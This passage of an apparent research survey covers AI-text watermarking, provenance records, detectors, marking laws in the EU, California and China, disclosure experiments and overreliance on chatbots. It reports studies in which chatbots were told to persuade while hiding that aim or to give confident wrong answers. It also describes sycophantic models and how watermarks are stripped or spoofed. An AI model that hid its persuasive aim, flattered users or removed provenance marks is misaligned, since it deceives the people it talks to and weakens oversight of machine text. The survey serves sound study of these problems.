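Translation into another language and back also replaces most of the original tokens. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested this on a newer kind of model that does not have to write from left to right. Paraphrase and back-translation both weakened the watermark, but using longer texts recovered some of the signal. Other designs tie the watermark to a text's meaning, which a good translation preserves. One such design, in *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026), survived translation into German and French better than its competitors. It was more robust to synonym substitution than to word deletion, and it weakened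 as the share of edited words grew. After paraphrase, which method performed best depended on the unmarked texts the researchers had used to set the false-alarm rate, so no method is clearly the best yet.

Someone can also plant a provider's watermark in text that the provider's model did not generate, which Dathathri and colleagues list among the known attacks as "spoofing". A person could then be falsely accused for reasons unrelated to chance, and a z-score of 8 would make the accusation look more convincing.

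### Signed records

A provenance record is a statement attached to a file that says where the file came from. The provider's software writes down that AI made the content, and perhaps which system and when. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from that provider and that nobody has changed the content since. The best-known format is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

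A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a z-score, since forging one would normally require stealing the key. It is also much easier to lose, because a PDF or Word document can carry a signature but a paragraph copied out of a chat window cannot. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which a group of experts led by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann drafted to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, therefore requires signed metadata for files but not for what it calls free-form text, such as the words in a chat or on a website.

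A provider can also keep a record of its outputs on its own servers. Russell suggested this at the July 2023 Senate hearing (transcript by Hendrix), crediting the idea to the Global Partnership on AI. He thought it would be very difficult to recognise a short machine-written text if someone wanted to hide its origin. Providers would store every output in encrypted form, and a social media platform could check a post against the store without seeing anyone's private conversations. Dathathri and colleagues object that such a store needs scale and coordination and raises privacy concerns. The EU code allows logs of this kind only as a supplement to other marks. An exact match would miss a paraphrase, though a looser search might find one.

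### Detectors that guess from style

A style detector works without the cooperation of whoever ran the model. Its developer collects human and machine texts and trains a program to tell them apart, or picks a feature that tends to differ between them, such as how predictable each word is. The detector scores each new text, and the user sets a threshold above which the text counts as machine-written. With a lower threshold, the detector catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

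Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 10%. The detector catches 90% of the machine-written essays and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It flags 900 essays correctly and wrongly accuses 90 of the 9,000 honest students, so about one accusation in eleven is false. In general, if π is the share of essays by AI, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

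share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The answer depends as much on how many students cheat as on the detector:

| Essays by AI, out of 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False accusations | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 900 | 9 | 1% |

A watermark detector with a threshold of 4 should wrongly flag about 0.3 essays out of the 9,000 honest ones. However, it detects only watermarked text that nobody has thoroughly reworded.

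False-alarm rates have varied widely in practice. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native English speakers had written for the TOEFL test. On average the detectors wrongly labeled 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The likely reason is that people writing in a second language use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary, and these detectors treated predictable text as a sign of machine writing.

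Those detectors are now out of date. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one. The best commercial product made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages, and the open-source detector did far worse. A university that picks a good product may therefore be close to the last row of the table. But an average over a test set can hide a high error rate for one group, so a university with many foreign students needs the figure for them. Dathathri and colleagues warn that style detectors do poorly on languages and kinds of text missing from their training, and that the differences they rely on may shrink as models improve. In June 2026 the EU code's drafters judged that methods for recognising unmarked AI content were not mature enough to satisfy the AI Act.

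### Bengio's objection

At the July 2023 hearing, Amodei welcomed the watermarking commitments that leading companies had just made to the White House, and wanted the law to require labels as well. Bengio agreed, but said that "people are not all going to obey that law" and pointed out that several language models, including their weights, were already available to everyone.

The objection is strong because both the green list and SynthID-Text add the watermark in the software that picks each token from the model's probabilities, which is separate from the weights. A company that runs its own model controls that software, but someone who downloads the weights can run their own copy and leave the watermark out, without retraining the model or needing much skill. Signed records have a similar weakness, because a provider can't safely give its private key to everyone who downloads a model. The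 EU code makes an exception for local use for this reason.

Open models can also be used to remove watermarks from other companies' text. In Tamim and Khan's experiment, a small open-weight model stripped SynthID-Text's watermark from text written by a model with about six times as many weights. Someone who wants unmarked text from the best closed model can generate it there, then reword it with an open model on their own computer.

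As an immediate remedy, Bengio proposed that governments stop the release of more large pre-trained models, which very few companies could build at the time. This could only have limited future releases. Dathathri and colleagues, whose company watermarks its text, concede that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models. Still, many people who use AI text don't want to hide it and will use whatever service is convenient, so marks on those services would cover their text. Such marks help keep machine text out of training data, for example, but are much less useful against fraudsters. In practice, a mark can show that a text came from a particular provider, but the lack of one is no evidence that a human wrote it.

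### The marking duties now in force

The EU, California and China all have marking laws in force, but they treat text very differently.

| Law | Applies from | Text | Images, audio and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Machine-readable mark | Machine-readable mark |
| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | No duty | Hidden mark, and a visible label if the user wants one |
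| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible label, and a hidden one in files | Visible and hidden labels |

The European duty falls on the provider of the AI system, whose marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the maximum fine is the same as for a missing chatbot notice. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply, while others have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

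For files, the code requires both signed metadata and a watermark. For free-form text it requires only the watermark, and it exempts anything shorter than 200 tokens, which covers most emails and social media posts. Providers must also offer a free detection tool, though small providers may charge for heavy use. But they may restrict the part that reads text watermarks to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and the police, because the results might mislead other people. An ordinary reader who suspects a long letter came from a chatbot may therefore have no way to check. The reader would also have to guess which company's tool to try, since signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their tools work together.

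The code's robustness requirements exceed what text watermarks have achieved so far. It lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the "typical processing operations" that marks should survive, yet WaterPark found that a single rewrite by a chatbot prevented most detection. The code sets no minimum detection rate, and providers may use their own internal tests until recognised benchmarks exist. A provider with a weak text watermark can therefore argue, often correctly at present, that nothing better was feasible.

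Article 50 also requires deployers, the companies and organisations that use AI systems, to visibly label deepfakes and any text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. A news site that automatically publishes AI-written reports of council meetings has to label them. If an editor reviews each report and the site takes editorial responsibility, the reports do not need a visible label, although they should still contain the provider's hidden watermark. The AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, so authorities can act against a company that releases one without marking, but they can do little about an anonymous person who has switched the marking off.

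California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a later law, AB 853, moved the date to August. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. Tamim and Khan quote its requirement that a mark be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" in their case against text watermarks, but the marking requirements cover only images, video and audio, not text such as a student's essay written by a chatbot.

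The Act tries to deal with open models. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the hidden mark working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled it, though revoking a licence does not delete the file. From January 2027, websites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly host a system that omits the required marks. This puts the duty on a few large sites instead of many users, which may be more practical, but it only covers copies that people get from those sites.

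Of the three sets of rules, only China's require a visible label on ordinary chatbot text. The provider can put it at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in the middle of the text, or display it in the surrounding interface. Files must also carry a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for that label and, if they find it, tell readers that the post is AI-generated. If there is no metadata, the platform marks a post as possibly generated when the user declares it AI-made, and as suspected when the platform itself finds traces of AI. The suspected category relies on detection without a reliable mark, so it is subject to the base-rate problem.

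Users in China can still ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling. For at least six months, it must keep a record of who received the copy. Later readers may see no label, but the authorities can trace the text to the person who asked for it.

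## What people do when AI use is disclosed

The case for disclosure rests partly on a prediction that people will be better at judging a machine's output if they know a machine is involved. Experiments can test this, but they measure three things that people often confuse: whether people believe the label, whether they trust the sender less, and whether they get better at telling true content from false.

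Only the last is better judgement. Suppose readers rate true articles 7 out of 10 and false ones 5. If a label lowers both ratings by a point, readers have become more suspicious, but they are no better at telling the articles apart. The relevant measure is

discernment = average rating of true content − average rating of false content

An experiment therefore needs both kinds of content, and many experiments on AI labels used only one.

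### Persuasion and sales

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, that a human policy expert wrote it, or nothing about the author. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it might have reduced the persuasive effect by up to about a fifth. The label also did not significantly change how accurate participants judged the message to be or how willing they were to share it.

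The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies that few people have firm views on. The experiment therefore tested whether a label makes people resist a reasonable argument, not whether it helps them spot a false one.

A chatbot can also adapt its argument to the person. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested disclosure in live conversations in late July 2026, days before the European duty to disclose took effect. In the study, 1,500 British adults chatted with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, support rose by 13.1 points. When the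 notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The label failed even though 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. In every group, including the one with no label, 98–99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, so the label gave almost nobody new information. They had not known the chatbot's purpose, and learning it made them argue back more and think worse of the campaign. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had picked issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive, and participants had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could leave. The smaller shift does not mean participants ended up closer to the truth, since the policy might have been a good one.

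Customers who mistake a machine for a person can react much more strongly to disclosure. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites a large experiment by Luo and colleagues on AI sales, in which disclosure cut purchases by over 79%. That experiment, published in 2019, used automated phone calls to real customers of a financial company, so the disclosure affected real purchases. It predates today's language models, and customers may since have become used to automated callers.

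But new information cannot be the whole explanation. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of participants who saw no label thought AI had written the message, so the label gave many participants new information, yet it had no clear effect. Perhaps disclosure matters more to customers because they rely on the salesperson, whereas readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. Lost sales are evidence of better judgement only if the customers were better off without the product.

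### News and health advice

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the usual panel of online volunteers. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. Half saw a label at the end, with an AI icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It also lowered interest in the policy, but had no significant effect on support for it. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

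In an experiment described in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. One reason, according to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), is that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved.

Partial labelling may also make unlabelled content more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recounts that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people trust the others more, even after an explanation of the labelling policy. That finding concerns warnings on disputed content, but if AI labels work the same way, labelling by honest publishers would make unlabelled machine text more believable.

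More detailed notices can at least prompt people to check sources. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research on news disclosures that covered AI use, human oversight and accountability. These disclosures led readers to check sources more often but lowered trust and subscriptions, even though participants said they preferred the detail.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) told 1,502 American adults that advice to a fictional patient came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse's advice more credible, but whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. The surprising advice was also accurate, so participants marked down correct information because it was unexpected. Participants who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent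 and the human nurse as less competent than others did, so an AI label can raise trust as well as lower it. Participants' own health was not at stake. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't identify the source, so the results don't cover labels that people overlook.

Experts also favour advice they think a human wrote. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from an expert's, and 93.55% preferred whichever advice they believed the expert had written.

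Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, directly measured how well people distinguish accurate text from fabricated text. They asked 81 people to rate three short texts each, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual). Some of the texts were accurate, and others were fluent but made up.

| What readers saw beside the text | False text | True text | Discernment |
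|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel showing how many claims had been verified | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

True texts scored higher with the banner than without it, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the banner makes readers discount accurate text. At face value, this means the banner improved judgement. But no text appeared both with the banner and with nothing beside it. The false text with the banner was about quantum computing and the true ones were about silk and matcha, so the difference may come from the topics.

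The panel did better, but the researchers had made sure it was always right. Their automated version scored 0.535 at separating false answers from true ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers seem to benefit from knowing what supports a claim, if software can identify that support reliably.

### Trust in the sender

People who disclose that they used AI are trusted less, even when the work is the same. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found this in all 13 of its experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, by 18% when a firm disclosed AI use in its advertisements to investors, and by 20% when a graphic designer disclosed it to clients. Trust fell even when the person added that a human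 had reviewed the output, and the drop did not depend on whether disclosure was voluntary. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

A smaller experiment in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) shows what "trust" means in this research. Participants, 94 Americans, imagined working in a warehouse and reading the managing director's dismissal letter to a colleague. Half saw that ChatGPT had drafted it. They all then rated their trust in the director, including how comfortable they would be giving him an important task without being able to monitor him. Average trust was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it. The difference is moderate (0.46 standard deviations), but with so few people the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large.

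The participants also found the director less typical, less committed to his job and less authentic. These judgments may be reasonable, since a manager who leaves a dismissal letter to a chatbot may well have taken less care over it. The experiment measured trust in a stranger based on one act, and the loss of trust may be smaller for a colleague of ten years.

Other researchers have found similar penalties for different kinds of writing. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) collected 990 evaluations from 261 people across six kinds of communication for *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. Disclosure generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. Lewis (2026) reports in *Selling Advice* that Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found a penalty for creative writing in 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Ratings fell by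 an average of 6.2%, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*.

### The incentive to hide AI use

In spring 2026 the workplace software company Atlassian had 961 American office workers evaluate the same email from an imaginary colleague (*New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*). The workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-profile project when the colleague disclosed using AI. The drop was 8 points smaller when the colleague said that AI had helped the team rather than saved the colleague time.

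Schilke and Reimann found one thing worse than admitting AI use, which is having someone else reveal it. Whether hiding pays therefore depends on the chance of getting caught. If admission costs a person *a* in lost trust, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, hiding is the better bet when

p × e < a, or p < a / e

If admitting AI use lowers trust in the sender by 20 points and being found out lowers it by 40, hiding it loses less trust on average as long as the chance of being found out is below 50%. That chance is probably far lower for a short email that the sender has lightly reworded, because detectors need longer passages and watermarks rarely survive rewriting.

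Surveys suggest that many workers hide their AI use, but the figures vary with the question. Business Insider's *Researchers asked almost 50000 people how they use AI* reports that 57% of employees admitted hiding AI use and presenting its output as their own, in a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people worldwide. In HRreview's *UK workers ‘hide AI use and fear its social implications’*, a third of more than 1,500 British workers said they did not tell senior colleagues, and only 13% discussed it openly with them. By contrast, nearly 80% of the 1,006 American office workers in an Atlassian survey said they were open about it with managers and peers. These results may not conflict, since a person can be open about using AI in general and still pass off a particular AI-written report as their own. Surveys may also understate concealment, since they ask people to admit to it.

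Concealment may be declining. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) describes an annual survey by the software company WalkMe, in which the share of American workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. In a survey described in BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work*, the youngest workers who hid AI use feared judgement, while older ones mostly saw no need to mention it. Student surveys more often measure AI use than concealment, so they offer no comparable rate, but students who expect a lower mark for disclosing AI use also have a reason to hide it.

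Requiring everyone to disclose AI use does not remove the incentive to hide it, because people who comply are penalized and look worse than those who don't. Schilke and Reimann therefore argue that mandatory disclosure needs strong enforcement, and in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* they recommend tools such as AI detectors. But if a detector wrongly flags someone who wrote every word, that person receives the penalty for being exposed, which is heavier than the penalty for disclosing.

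Disclosure rules are much easier to enforce for chatbots that deal with the public. An inspector can open a chat window and check for a notice, but cannot easily find out whether AI drafted a manager's email. Companies also have a motive to hide their chatbots if customers still react as they did in the sales experiment.

The penalty may also shrink as AI use becomes normal. Atlassian found that people who said their workplace celebrates AI use hardly judged others as lazy for disclosing it. But the comparison wasn't randomised, and people who like AI may choose to work in such places.

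### The right to know

The "absolute right to know" that Stuart Russell asked the Senate for in 2023 does not depend on any of these effects. On this view, it wrongs people to deceive them about whether they are dealing with a human, even if the conversation would have gone the same way. Similarly, a patient who learns afterwards that a trainee performed their operation can object even though it succeeded.

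Evidence suggests that people care about the source for its own sake. *More Human or More AI?* cites research in which news readers wanted to know about AI involvement regardless of its effect on accuracy or trust. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people may choose a human even when they consider the AI's response better. Hiding the source takes that choice away. Most label experiments can't measure this loss because they assign people to a message or a chatbot instead of letting them decide whether to engage.

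A critic can reply that wanting to know about AI use does not create a right to know, and that such a right has drawbacks: workers who admit using AI lose standing, and readers may discount accurate articles. These drawbacks are greater when a rule makes every employee declare AI help with an email than when it makes a company identify its chatbot. The employee still takes responsibility for the email, but a customer who mistakes a chatbot for a person wrongly believes that someone is there. The argument for a right to know is therefore most convincing for conversations.

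Experiments can show that an AI label by itself does little to protect people from persuasion, which weakens the case for labels if protection is the only reason given for them. Experiments can't settle whether people are owed the truth about whom they are talking to, but the results can help us decide what a right to know should cover. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment already knew that they were talking to a machine, but those who didn't get the fuller notice did not know that a campaign had instructed it to change their minds and hide the attempt.

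## Why people accept wrong answers from a model

People who know that a machine wrote an answer still have to judge whether it is right and act on that judgment. To measure how often they fail, researchers deliberately include wrong answers and check whether people reject them.

### Two rates, and the score that hides them

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) counts both accepting wrong output and delegating the wrong task as overreliance. Underreliance means ignoring good output or avoiding a useful system. Both are behaviors, whereas trust is an attitude, so someone who distrusts a chatbot may still paste in its answer to meet a deadline.

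When each output is clearly right or wrong, two rates capture both failures:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Reliance is appropriate when both rates are low. Some experiments report only how often the person and the model together reach the right answer, which can hide very different behaviour. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. Three people use it, and each finds the right answer whenever they reject a wrong one.

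| User | Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | Right outputs rejected, of 80 | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| B | 10 | 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 80% |
| C | 0 | 20 | 0% | 25% | 80% |

User A never thinks about the answers and user C is far too suspicious, yet they get the same score. If harder questions reduce the model's accuracy to 50% and the users' habits stay the same, A's score falls to 50% and C's rises to about 88%.

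Even the two rates can be misleading, because a person who gives the same answer as the model may have reached it alone. Researchers therefore sometimes ask people for an answer before showing them the model's, then count how often they switch. For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far people move toward the model's answer. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the model's 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

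Ibrahim and colleagues point out that all these measures work better for a single answer than for a conversation. A user may keep the argument of a paragraph but reject its figures, or pick up an idea in the second message that shapes the rest of the conversation. Career advice may have no right answer to compare with, so they suggest asking people later whether they achieved what they wanted. They concede that most evidence of harm outside experiments comes from isolated cases, such as lawyers who filed invented citations. They attribute this partly to the lack of good measures, which is plausible but hard to test until such measures exist.

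### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents.

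About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on a random subset of questions and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, always with a short, confident explanation. Those with access opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of its right ones.

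| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because access to the chatbot and its errors were both assigned at random. That drop includes questions on which participants never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which they opened it, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 percentage points.

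Right and wrong advice were about equally common, and participants who had the chatbot scored about 51% overall, five points more than those without it. A company that measured only this joint accuracy would correctly conclude that the tool helped, but it would not see that its staff followed four out of five wrong answers.

Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that the person adopts the machine's answer as their own instead of working one out. Their results fit that description, but also a simpler one, in which people who find a puzzle hard take the best help available and cannot judge it.

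### Fluent wording and borrowed confidence

The word probabilities behind a model's answer contain some information about whether it is right, but the reader sees only the words. To measure how much of this information is lost, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 122 people 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

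The measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would score 50%. The models' own probabilities scored 75–78%, but the participants' estimates scored only 59–60%. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the participants' misjudgement was overconfidence in the model.

Another 179 people saw explanations that varied in wording and length. Participants' confidence fell when an answer began with "I am not sure". It rose as answers got longer, from bare statements of about nine words to explanations of typically 64 to 115 words. But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference too small to matter.

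One reason people accept wrong answers is that a model can explain them persuasively, even though the explanation is just more text from the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes between whether an explanation seems coherent to a reader and whether it matches how the model reached its output. When an explanation seems coherent but doesn't match that process, a reader who finds it persuasive gains confidence for no good reason.

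These experiments used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o), and the researchers picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50–63% of the time. Today's models would get more of them right. But a chat window normally shows words without probabilities, and training may favour confident wording, because developers train chatbots on human ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct.

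Steyvers and colleagues also found that scepticism alone does not help much. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Participants lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model's answers.

Having a chatbot makes people less likely to say they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text and a model that got nearly all of them wrong.

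In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In another, the advice appeared automatically, as it does above search results, and only 1% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% without advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the chatbot raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 when no money was at stake, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

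Someone who has forgotten a film and consults a source that is usually right about films is behaving reasonably. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been doing this, because the chatbot was unreliable. But the participants did not know that, and several leading models did get most of the film details right. The experiment also compared a chatbot's answer only with no answer, so a wrong tip from a stranger might have had a similar effect. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw suggests that human and chatbot advice might have different effects because human experts hesitate, qualify what they say and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to think again. A chatbot rarely gives such signals.

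The confidence people pick up from a model can last after they stop using it. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence that an AI system expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident system remained more confident after they stopped working with it. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it.

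### Flattery and agreement

Models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that training on human ratings can strengthen this tendency, presumably because raters like being agreed with. Sycophancy encourages overreliance because agreement looks like confirmation. If a user asks whether a mole is harmless in a way that shows they hope it is, and the model says yes, the answer looks like a second opinion but only repeats the user's own.

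In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its responses as better and trusted it more, so people affected this way are unlikely to complain. The experiments did not measure how often people accepted false statements, and a quarrel between friends has no verifiably correct answer.

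In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, the chatbot's wrong answer was usually the user's first thought, and the chatbot confirmed it with an explanation. The study can't show how much this mattered, because the chatbot never gave a wrong answer that seemed strange, which people might reject more often.

### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and sometimes it is not worth it. If a check always finds the error, costs *c*, and a missed error costs *L*, then checking an answer from a model with accuracy *a* pays when

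(1 − a) × L > c

Suppose a check takes five minutes and a missed error wastes an hour. If the model is right 90% of the time, each check saves six minutes on average, so checking is worthwhile. At 98%, it saves just over one minute, and a sensible user stops checking. That user will accept some wrong answers and so have a high overreliance rate, even though the decision not to check was sound. If a missed error would waste ten hours, the same decision would be unsound, because each check would save twelve minutes. The serious mistake is therefore to check high-stakes answers, such as a drug dosage, as little as low-stakes ones, such as a film recommendation.

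People rely on a chatbot somewhat less when mistakes cost them money. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants with money at stake asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 for those without. They also answered 17% of questions correctly instead of 10%, but people without a chatbot did much better, at 33%. Payments this small are weak evidence of how a surgeon or a lawyer would behave, who has far more to lose but also less time.

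Shaw and Nave offered participants a 20-cent bonus and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Because participants got both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. The effect was larger than in the film experiments, which suggests that feedback helped, although the tasks also differed. People rarely get such immediate feedback outside a laboratory.

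Lack of time seems to matter less than one might expect. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 participants, some had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. But people with the limit did not consult the chatbot more often, and they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% among people with unlimited time.

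Having a ready answer may discourage people from checking it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse. It also warns that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance, since some people hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when it is far more accurate than they are.

### Habit

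In the best-known experiment on habit, from 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. People whose system performed at a steady level caught about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose system kept switching between good and poor performance caught about four-fifths. People apparently learned to stop checking the gauges when the system performed steadily. However, the participants were busy with two other tasks, and a gauge is easier to check than a model's answer about tax law.

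Shaw and Nave's results suggest how people could form a habit of accepting a chatbot's answers without checking them, although seven puzzles are too few to form one. Users learn only from the errors they notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers and its user catches one in five, roughly the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice. The user sees 20 errors, so a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 98% of the time. The user counts each missed error as a success, which makes checking the next answer seem less worthwhile.

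People who already trust AI are more likely to accept its wrong answers. In the 359-person experiment, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5. Trust also predicted following the chatbot in the time-pressure experiment. The evidence that intelligence protects people is weaker, because higher scores on a short intelligence test were protective in the 359-person experiment but made no clear difference in the time-pressure one.

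Long use of a model may also weaken people's ability to check its answers. Shaw and Nave cite studies of endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI did worse at diagnosis without it. If that happens widely, people who start checking again may no longer be good at it.

### What overreliance looks like on screen

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in how people used a mouse and keyboard. They recruited 77 people, whose average age was 22, through two universities and gave them a GPT-4-based chatbot that contained planted errors. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word article about sneezing, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

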